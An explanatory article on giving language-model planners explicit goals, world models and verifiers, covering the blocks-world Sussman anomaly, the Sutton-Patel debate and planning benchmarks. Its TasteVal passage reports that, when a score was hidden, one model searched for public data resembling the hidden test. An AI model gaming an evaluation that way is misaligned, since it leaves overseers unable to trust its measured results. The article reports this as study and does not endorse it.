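# Giving language-model planners explicit goals, world models and step-by-step evaluation

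## What a planner needs and what a language model supplies

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing in advance a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to one that meets a goal. STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971, introduced the notation on which most later planning programs build. It describes a planning problem as a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes.

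A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When asked for a plan, it produces fluent text in the form of one, and the plan is often good. But it can write the plan without stating the goal separately, working out what an action will do, or checking one step before writing the next. A developer can add components around the model to do these things. Their roles are easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

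### Three blocks

Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. A robot arm can move one block at a time. The block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it, and the arm can put it on the table or on another clear block. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This problem is called the "Sussman anomaly" after Gerald Sussman, who came across it during the doctoral research at MIT that led to his thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973).

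The plan "Put B on C, then put A on B" fails at its second step, though it sounds right because it takes the two halves of the goal in turn and builds the tower from the bottom up. The first step is legal, since B and C both have free tops, and it achieves half the goal. But A was already under C and is now under B as well, so it can't be moved.

Taking the halves in the other order fails too. To get A onto B, the arm first moves C to the table and then moves A. Now B has A on top of it, and the arm cannot put B on C without undoing what it has just done. The plan that works is this:

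1. Move C from A to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Step 1 achieves neither half of the goal. It starts the work for "A on B", but the plan achieves "B on C" before finishing that work. *Blocks World*, a set of teaching notes from Cardiff University, gives the same solution as six operations because it counts picking up and putting down separately. It draws the usual lesson that a planner has to work on such subproblems together.

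### The parts of a planner

A **state** describes everything about the situation that matters to the task at one moment. Here a short list of facts is enough: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear, and C is clear. The list omits the blocks' colour because it doesn't affect the task.

An action has **preconditions**, which must hold before anyone can take it, and **effects**, the changes it makes. Moving A from the table onto B requires that A is on the table, that A is clear and that B is clear. Afterwards A is on B, and B is no longer clear. If *s* is the set of facts true now, and an action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts it makes true add(*a*) and facts it makes false del(*a*), then the arm may take *a* only when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

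*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

That formula is a **world model**, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It is explicit because one can query it on its own, whereas a world model that exists only in a neural network's weights is implicit. Applying a world model repeatedly produces a chain of states called a **rollout**. A rollout shows the flaw in the tempting plan before any block moves. After "B on C", the state lacks the fact "A is clear", which the next action needs.

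A **goal test** is a procedure, separate from the planner, that checks whether a state meets the goal. For the blocks, it checks only whether A is on B and B is on C. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state passes the goal test. A **verifier** accepts or rejects a step or a whole plan, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. Checking preconditions along a rollout and running the goal test at the end makes a sound verifier for the blocks, but only because the formula describes this toy world exactly. A mistake in the list of effects would allow it to accept bad plans.

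The remaining part is a **value function**, which estimates how likely the planner is to reach the goal from a given state. In the blocks world, the number of moves still needed can stand in for that likelihood, since each extra move is another chance to go wrong. The obvious shortcut, counting how much of the goal is already true, turns out badly. Three first moves are legal:

| First move | Halves of the goal true afterwards | Fewest further moves needed |
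|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 |
| B onto C | 1 | 4 |

The count ranks the worst move, putting B on C, first. The goal is three moves away from the starting position. Putting B on C looks like progress, but it leaves the arm more than three moves from the goal.

Put together, the parts form a loop: propose some actions, predict what each would do, test the result, score it and choose.

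```
function make_plan(state, goal, limit):
    if goal_test(state, goal): return []
    steps = []
    while length(steps) < limit:
        options = []
        for action in propose(state, goal):              # propose
            if not preconditions_hold(action, state):
                continue
            next = predict(state, action)                # predict
            if goal_test(next, goal):                    # test
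                return steps + [action]
            options.add(action, next, value(next, goal)) # score
        if options is empty: return failure
        action, state = the option with the best value   # choose
        steps.append(action)
    return failure
```

With a value function that scores states higher the fewer moves they are from the goal, the loop moves C to the table, then chooses B onto C from six legal moves, and reaches the goal on its third pass. If the value function is replaced with the count of goal facts and nothing else changes, the loop chooses B onto C first. The only legal move from there is B back to the table, which restores the starting position. The loop then repeats these two moves until it hits the limit, even though all its predictions are correct and all its moves are legal.

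**Search** solves this problem by generating several possible next steps, comparing them, and going back when one leads nowhere, instead of committing to whichever step scored best at the time. A program can try all 13 arrangements of three blocks, but ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements, so a good value function matters much more.

### What a prompt supplies

Suppose someone gives a language model the three-block problem and asks for a plan. The model computes a probability for every possible next word from the text so far. A program then draws a word, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of an answer *w*₁ … *w*ₙ to a prompt *c* is the product of p(*w*ᵢ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) from *i* = 1 to *n*.

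The goal is part of *c* and influences every word of the answer, but only as text among other text. No operation compares the state after the last step with the goal. The model ends its answer when an end marker becomes the likely continuation, which depends on how answers of this kind usually end. "Then put A on B" is a very natural sentence to follow "Put B on C", even when another block is lying on A. Only the model's weights can lower the sentence's probability because of that block, and they might not.

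The first popular attempt to do better put a program around the model. AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released in 2023, took a goal from its user in plain language and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, break it into tasks, prioritize them and carry them out, with plug-ins for web browsing and other tools. It kept a record of its work in external memory and fed parts of it back into the prompt so that GPT-4 could assess the situation, correct itself and add new tasks to the queue before the cycle repeated. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima created a similar program, BabyAGI, in the same weeks by having GPT-4 write the code.

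AutoGPT quickly rose to the top of GitHub, the code-sharing site, but accomplished very little. It went off on tangents, left tasks unfinished and got stuck in loops, sometimes repeating a command to do nothing, so users had to monitor it. The successes they reported were mostly in market research, and GPT-4 could already do most of that work when prompted by hand.

AutoGPT had a proposer, a memory and real feedback from its tools, but lacked other parts of the planning loop. Its memory held text about past work, which is weaker than an explicit state. It acted without first predicting the results, and the same model that proposed tasks also judged whether they were finished or worth doing next. Such an agent can go in circles, much as the block-stacking loop does with a bad value function. It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the missing parts and how much from GPT-4's own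 limits, because nobody was running controlled comparisons.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) describes how an agent can fail when it acts over many steps without a reliable picture of the state. It can break a constraint, use up something it cannot recover, rule out an action it will need later, or treat an intermediate state as the finished task. One error about the state then undermines the decisions that rest on it. The paper proposes addressing these failures in the harness, the program that gives a language model tools, memory, checks and a loop in which to act. A harness can store the state outside the model, check preconditions, and verify that an action changed what it should have changed. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code already work in this kind of environment, where they can run a project's tests to check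 the goal without relying on their own judgment of whether the task is done. But a more elaborate harness does not guarantee better results. Of the two general-purpose harnesses the paper compared, the heavier one fully completed 31% of its tasks and the lighter one 25%, a difference too small to establish an advantage.

### A missing part is not a missing ability

A system with no world model component may still be able to predict what its actions will do. A person can solve the three-block problem by looking at it, without writing down any states. A network's weights might likewise encode something that serves the same purpose as the formula above, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

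The parts of a planner can also appear in the text a model writes. Reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, may well write that C is on A, so A cannot move until C does. Such a passage contains a state and a precondition check. No separate program enforces them, so the model can skip the check next time or get it wrong, but it still seems to have done some checking.

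Lacking a world model is easily confused with lacking a way to use one. *Reasoning with Language Model Is Planning with World Model*, an early paper on the subject from 2023, attributes the planning failures of language models to their lack of an internal world model, yet it uses the same language model as the world model. The model is prompted separately to propose a step and to predict the state that step would lead to, and a search algorithm works over the answers. If that helps at all, then the weights could already predict states to some degree, and the model lacked a procedure for eliciting and using those predictions. Gu and colleagues, in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, rely on the same possibility when they have a model simulate how a website will respond to a click.

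The case for adding explicit goals, world models and step-by-step evaluation has to rest on what they offer beyond the implicit versions a language model already has. A builder can inspect an explicit part, test it on its own and replace it. Whether it also improves the plans depends on how good the implicit version was.

### Sutton's argument, and the replies

Richard Sutton thinks the problem is more fundamental than a missing procedure. He invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. He made his case against language models at length in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

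Sutton starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that predicting the next word is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world, including which word comes next. He also does not accept that a language model has a world model. In his view, a world model predicts what will happen if you do something, whereas a language model has learned to mimic what people, who do have world models, would say.

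Sutton then argues that language models lack ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, and a prediction about the world is right or wrong depending on what happens next. A language model in use gets neither kind of correction, because nothing in the set-up defines what it should have said. Sutton therefore rejects the popular idea that imitating human text gives a model a good "prior", a starting set of beliefs for later learning from experience. A prior is a first guess at some truth, and he thinks the framework doesn't define any such truth.

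The agent he would build instead resembles the planning loop. It has a policy, which determines what to do in a situation; a value function; a perception component, which constructs the state; and a transition model, his name for a world model. Unlike the planning loop, it learns all of these from its own experience and never stops learning. He illustrates the value function with chess, where taking an opponent's piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move, long before the game ends.

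Patel replied that a language model will predict what a user is likely to say next if you ask it. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the prediction turned out wrong, since nothing in it would change. Patel pointed to chains of thought in which a model drops one approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. He also asked why a model did not have the goal of getting problems right when reinforcement learning on top of language training had brought it to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

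Sutton replied to that last question that mathematics is different because it is computational, "more like standard planning", and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. In the empirical world, he said, a system has to learn consequences because it cannot work them out by reasoning alone. By that standard the three blocks belong with mathematics, since their rules are complete, a program can compute every consequence, and the goal test is exact. The same is true of any task whose rules someone can write down in full. Sutton's objection applies to other tasks, such as running a business or caring for a patient, where nobody can write the formula for *s′*.

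A week later, Patel replied more fully in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He treats imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one word and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. He concedes that this reward measures what a human was likely to write. But models have since trained on real tests of success, such as whether a program works, and he argues that they could not have begun to pass those tests without first training on human text. He also objects that Sutton defines a world model by the process Sutton believes is necessary to build one, when the term should refer to a capability.

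Patel seems right on that point. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* notes that the formal definition of a world model in reinforcement learning requires only that a system take a state and an action and compute something from which one can predict the next state. The definition doesn't depend on where the system got its knowledge. An engineer can test whether a model predicts what happens when B goes onto C by asking it a few hundred times and counting the correct answers.

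Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and later director of AI at Tesla, attacked the comparison with animals that Sutton relies on heavily. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy answered that the field is building ghosts rather than animals, and that animals do not learn from scratch in the way Sutton suggests, because evolution has done much of the learning for them.

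Patel also concedes a good deal to Sutton. He accepts that a model gets very little information from each long attempt if it learns only whether the attempt succeeded, and that it does not go on learning in use as an animal does. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a conversation about the new company, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and repeatedly points out that their weights never change in use. Javed, his co-founder, argues that agents should plan with simulators they have learned themselves, because an agent can correct its own model whenever events contradict it, while errors in a model written by people remain until a person notices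 them.

That is a fair warning to anyone who writes a world model by hand, though it matters little for a model of blocks on a table. Sutton also wants more from world models than most engineers do. At a conference in July 2026, he complained that the industry was reducing them to low-level physics simulators, according to the Chinese journalist 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He wants a model to answer whether you would be happy if you took a certain job.

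His argument is about learning, and a builder who only wants valid plans can accept much of it. If a language model has no goal of its own and no ground truth, the user can supply the goal as a test, and a simulator or the world can supply the ground truth, so neither has to be stored in the model's weights.

### Model-based planning

Arguments about whether language models can plan persist partly because people on both sides use "world model" and "planning" loosely. Open Philanthropy gave Jennifer Lin $70,000 to write a public report on whether language models have the cognitive ability of model-based planning. She began by defining model-based planning as a process that one could, in principle, look for in a trained network's information processing. Under this definition, a system does model-based planning when, before committing to an action, it predicts the states that several candidate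 actions would lead to, carries those predictions forward over a number of steps, and chooses by comparing the results with the goal.

A network could do all of this without separate programs, either internally or by writing intermediate states into its chain of thought. The second approach depends heavily on whether words can capture the state. Five facts describe the blocks completely, but a cluttered kitchen or a web page halfway through a purchase is much harder to describe without leaving out something that matters later.

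The definition also distinguishes between systems that give the same answer. A model asked to solve the Sussman anomaly may print the correct three steps because it has planned, or because the solution has been in textbooks for decades. Mitchell describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that orders models by the questions they can answer, from a look-up table through a map and a clockwork model of the planets to a full simulator. A look-up table is enough for the standard problem, but it fails if the table under the blocks has room for only two stacks. Step 1 of the textbook plan is then illegal, the arm can reach only four arrangements, including the starting one, and the correct answer is that no plan exists.

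## Measure how often the model's own plans fail

Before adding parts to a language model, a developer needs to know how often the model fails on tasks like those it will face in use, and where its plans go wrong. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a new part helped. The measurement may also show that the model plans well enough alone, which was very unlikely in 2023 but is now possible.

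### Why reading the plans is not enough

People are bad at judging a model's plans by reading them. A plan for a wedding or a kitchen job has no agreed list of actions and preconditions, so readers fill in the gaps when the plan seems sensible. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 critical study by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, argues that readers give the benefit of the doubt to plans nobody could carry out. Conversation adds another problem, because a person who keeps pointing out flaws until the plan works may have done the planning. The paper compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

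The same study gave 48 people GPT-4's suggested plans for block-stacking problems. Three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their own answer. That rate is low, but the problems had at most five blocks, so people could check a plan by moving the blocks in their head, which few would try with a 60-step plan.

### Building the test

A program can judge the plans instead. VAL, a validator that the International Planning Competition has used, does this for tasks written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard notation for actions, states and goals. For a simple task, a developer can write a validator in an afternoon:

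```
function check(plan, start, goal):
    state = start
    for i, step in enumerate(plan):
        if step does not parse as a known action: return "malformed", i
        if pre(step) is not a subset of state:    return "inapplicable", i
        state = (state \ del(step)) ∪ add(step)
    if goal_test(state, goal): return "valid"
    return "goal missed"
```

Recording which of these outcomes occurred, and at which step, is useful because they call for different repairs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks with several styles of prompt. When the models had to write the whole plan in advance, 89% of their failed plans on solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were much rarer. A developer who saw those numbers would start with a precondition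 check. But Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, prompted directly, produced plans that ran without error on 45% of the tasks and reached the goal on only 25%, so it also needed a goal test. All four were older models that do not write long chains of thought, and these percentages won't carry over to current models.

The tasks should be new, because published ones leak into training data. For the blocks, a generator only has to draw two random arrangements, one for the start and one for the goal. Some tasks should have no solution, because a test with only solvable tasks can't show whether a model recognizes impossible ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package had to go. Their models recognized an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts and wrongly gave up on a solvable one once in 1,440.

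The tasks also need to vary in difficulty, and plan length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Moving 14 balls between two rooms takes a long plan that repeats one simple pattern, while a short block-stacking plan can require careful ordering. For large tasks, even finding the length of the shortest plan takes a lot of computation. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that an old heuristic from classical planning estimates this length well. The heuristic measures how hard the goal would be to reach if actions never made any fact false. Across three kinds of task, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by actual shortest plan length, far better than a neural network they had built for the purpose.

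Forty tasks are too few to measure the failure rate reliably. A score of 67.5% on 40 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 80%, so a developer could add a useless component, see a ten-point gain by chance, and keep it. With 400 tasks, the margin shrinks to about five points either way.

Renaming the symbols shows how much a model depends on familiar words. The developer replaces each name, such as "stack" or "clear", with its own random string throughout the task, then translates the model's plan back before checking it. The preconditions, effects and shortest plans stay the same, and a classical planner, which finds plans by searching over the formal description, performs as before. Drew McDermott introduced such tasks to the planning competition in 1998 to check that the entrants did not depend on particular domains.

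Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 block-stacking tasks while gradually renaming the symbols. It produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the ordinary names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. As more names were replaced, it wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions, but it never declined to answer.

The score on renamed problems helps diagnose how much the model relies on familiar words, but it shouldn't be used to forecast performance in real use. Real users say "truck" when they mean a truck, and it is fair for the model to use that information. But a large drop in score after renaming is a warning for anyone whose application has its own jargon or uses ordinary words in unusual senses.

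Finally, the developer should run a classical planner on the same tasks. If it solves all of them in seconds and the rules already exist in formal notation, there may be no reason to have a language model search for the plan.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues applied most of these methods to the GPT models of the time. Their tasks included 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks and 200 logistics problems, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. GPT-4 performed best, but only about 12% of its plans were valid on average across the domains. Given one worked example, it solved 34% of the block problems and 14% of the logistics problems. Of 50 people who each tried one of the block problems, 39 found a valid plan.

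Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 block problems when the actions had their original names. It solved one when "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", and none when the names were random strings. The paper concluded that any planning success the models had probably came from matching patterns in text.

To find out what was wrong with the failed plans, they checked them again under more forgiving rules. One version ignored all preconditions, so any action could follow any other. Another ignored deletions, so a fact that was once true stayed true. The two wrong plans for the Sussman anomaly show how this separates different mistakes:

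| Plan | Ordinary rules | Preconditions ignored | Deletions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C, A onto B | fails | passes | fails |
| C to the table, A onto B, B onto C | fails | passes | passes |

The shorter plan is missing a step, so it fails even if deletions are ignored. The longer plan has all the right steps but in the wrong order, which wouldn't matter if actions never made facts false.

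With both relaxations, a plan can fail only if part of the goal was false at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. About 39% of GPT-4's block-stacking plans still failed. Those plans left out a move that the goal itself named, which is a worse error than putting the right moves in the wrong order.

The same research group's benchmark, PlanBench, became a standard test. Its block problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, but the renamed version stayed hard for a surprisingly long time. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved none of 600 renamed PlanBench problems, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2% and Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%. On 100 flight-planning tasks with ordinary names, GPT-5.2 scored 64.2% and Claude 4.6 scored 97.9%.

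### Frontier models against competition planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the block problems have hundreds of blocks, and the longest plans have more than a thousand steps. Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the answer. The classical planners included LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

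| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 conclusion therefore no longer holds for language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, is too small to rank it above Scorpion Maidu. But a model that writes out its answer without the help of a planning program now performs about as well as a program that specialists built to search for plans.

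Results differ widely between domains, so an average over these eight is a poor guide to performance in a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks where planetary rovers must divide the work of collecting samples and sending back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini solved 36 of the elevator tasks, while all three classical planners solved all 45. The models do best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times.

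Renaming did not make the tasks entirely unfamiliar. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought, which is open to inspection, shows that the model often recognized a domain from its structure alone. For example, it identified the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when every name was a random string. It consistently recognized four domains and never recognized the other four, but the net loss from renaming was seven tasks in each group. Recognition may well help on particular tasks, but it can't explain the renamed score, because the loss should then have been larger in the unrecognized domains.

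Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however wasteful. In the blocks problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch. This avoids the difficulty of the Sussman anomaly, because building from the bottom up always works once every block is on the table, but it moves many blocks that could have stayed put. If each move costs money, a developer should compare plan lengths as well as success rates. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

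The classical planners also need far less computing power. They typically took seconds on one processor core for the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. When a classical planner fails, it normally returns no plan, but a language model usually returns something that looks like one. Without VAL, a user would have had no easy way to tell Gemini's 245 valid answers from the rest.

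GPT-5.2 scored 6.2% on PlanBench's small renamed problems, which is hard to reconcile with these results, since GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 renamed block problems here, many of them far larger. Differences in prompts and reasoning settings seem a likelier explanation than a loss of ability between versions. A developer should choose the prompt and settings before measuring and keep them constant. The measurement should also be repeated when the model changes, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, is no longer the latest.

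### Errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the plan, then a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This is the basis for the common claim that small errors make long plans fail, and it explains why a modest gain in accuracy per step can have a large effect on a long task.

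Forecasting task success from average per-step accuracy is misleading when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and gets 90% of steps right on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. In general, if per-step accuracy *p* varies across tasks of *n* steps, the average of *pⁿ* is at least as high as the average *p* raised to the power *n*, so the forecast is too low.

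GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of the elevator tasks. If errors were independent, a model would need 99.96% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of doing that. But an elevator plan repeats the same few moves for each passenger, so a model that gets the routine right will get nearly every step right.

Repairing errors also raises the success rate. If an agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm, 99% accuracy per step is equivalent to 99.9%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is the main reason to check steps as they happen. Repair only works where actions can be undone, or where the check comes before the action.

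The formula can also be too optimistic, because one mistake may cause others and later steps may be harder when there is more to keep track of. It is therefore better to measure success at several lengths and check whether the formula fits. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 87% of one-step tasks, 81% of two-step tasks and 64% of three-step tasks. Starting from 87%, the formula predicts 76% for two steps, which is too low, and 66% for three, which is about right. These results are not enough to justify extrapolating to a hundred steps. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliability falls as tasks get longer.

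### Losing track of the state

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, looked at what goes wrong first. They built three simulated tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools that depend on one another's outputs. They could vary how many facts an agent had to track and how many of those facts each action depended on. The agent kept a written record of the state, used it to choose each action, and updated it after each result. Because the simulator stored the true state, they could check the agent's record against it at every step.

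In the task with rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. A finer scan showed that success dropped sharply at around 14. The agent's record of the state usually went wrong before its actions did. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near such a drop, depending on the task and the model, the record had stopped matching the true state in most respects before the first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of the runs.

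The order of events is the most useful finding here, because a developer who logs the agent's stated state can often see a failure coming. The comparison with water suddenly boiling is less convincing. Song and Cai argue that if errors merely accumulated, success would decline gradually as the load rose. But over 40 steps, the limit in their main experiment, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 8% per step cuts success from 67% to under 4%, so a smooth increase in errors can look like a sudden collapse. They also chose their main task partly because a pilot had shown a large drop in it. Stronger models did not always last longer, since GPT-4o-mini held out to about 19 and the larger GPT-4o only to about 16. All the models were small or old.

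An agent that can check the true state needn't rely on its own record, but it may not check. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also ran their tasks with agents that acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state at any point. The agents were told to ask if unsure and warned that an inapplicable action would end the attempt, yet they checked the state just before only 7% of their actions. The best agent, using GPT-4o, solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 77.5% for the same model when it wrote the whole plan in advance. The agent could also have planned to the end before acting, so the extra freedom made things worse, at least for these older models. A harness that supplies the state automatically would be safer than one that supplies it only on request.

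### Plans that no program can check

No validator exists for a research proposal or a marketing campaign. Some requirements, such as a budget or a deadline, may be checkable one at a time, but partial scores can mislead because parts of a plan may conflict. In *PlanningBench* (2026), a collection of generated planning tasks, failures often come from such conflicts, even though the model has interpreted the task correctly. Somebody has to carry out a whole research plan to find out whether it is good.

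For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on language models to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Other experts then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from, and Si's team compared these scores with those reviewers had given the ideas alone in an earlier study. All scores are out of ten.

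| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which shows that reviewers had overrated them. The study does not show that the AI ideas were worse, because with so few projects the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

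The reviewers' comments explain much of this. Reviewers who saw only the ideas tended to assume that the method would work, and wrote that the paper would be exciting if it did. Reviewers said little about missing comparisons or how much computing the methods needed until they saw real experiments. The AI ideas also required less realistic resources. Six of them called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the conclusion. On most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

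The ideas came from a model that is now very old, and all of them concerned ways of prompting language models. Newer models may have better ideas, but the reviewers' weakness has nothing to do with the model's age. It is the same weakness that makes people accept plausible plans in a kitchen. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and its results suggest that the details remain the harder part. The proposals matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. However, the comparison measures resemblance, and an approach that nobody published might still have worked.

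Choosing experiments one after another is easier to score, because each result is a fact. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding model, the same for everyone, does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem is the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

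The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it gets better results from limited computing time than the best of the human experts. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

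The records of the attempts show where the models are still weak. The best human experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so its apparent improvements could easily have been luck. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions.

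Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict an experiment's score, which directly tests a world model where nobody can write down the rules. Repeating the previous score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61, measured relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error is roughly halfway between these two values. When a modified harness made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early, and its efficiency rose by 38%. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 14% to a gain of 118%, so this is only a hint that explicit predictions help.

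These problems all came with a clear score, which the models could check as often as they liked. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and told the models only that a hidden one existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few to make the drop statistically significant, and the human experts, who had the score, might have slowed down as much without it. In almost every attempt, both models built their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

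## Write the goal as a test

A developer who writes the goal test before the agent starts does not have to rely on improvised tests like those in *TasteVal*.

Isolating a goal means storing it outside the acting model's context (the text the model reads before it writes its next words), in a form that a program or a judge can apply to any state. A sentence in the prompt meets neither condition. It may drop out of the context during a long run, and until then the acting model alone decides whether its work satisfies the sentence.

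### Conditions on a single state

The strictest form is a list of facts that must be true. In PDDL, the three-block goal looks like this:

```
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

If *g* is the set of goal facts and *s* is the state, the test passes when *g* ⊆ *s*. The starting state, {C on A, A on the table, B on the table, B clear, C clear}, contains neither goal fact, so the test fails. The state after the three-step plan, {A on B, B on C, C on the table, A clear}, contains both, so the test passes.

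The condition doesn't specify what is under C. With three blocks that doesn't matter, because C can only be on the table. With a fourth block, a tower built on top of it would also pass, and the person who asked for the tower might not want that.

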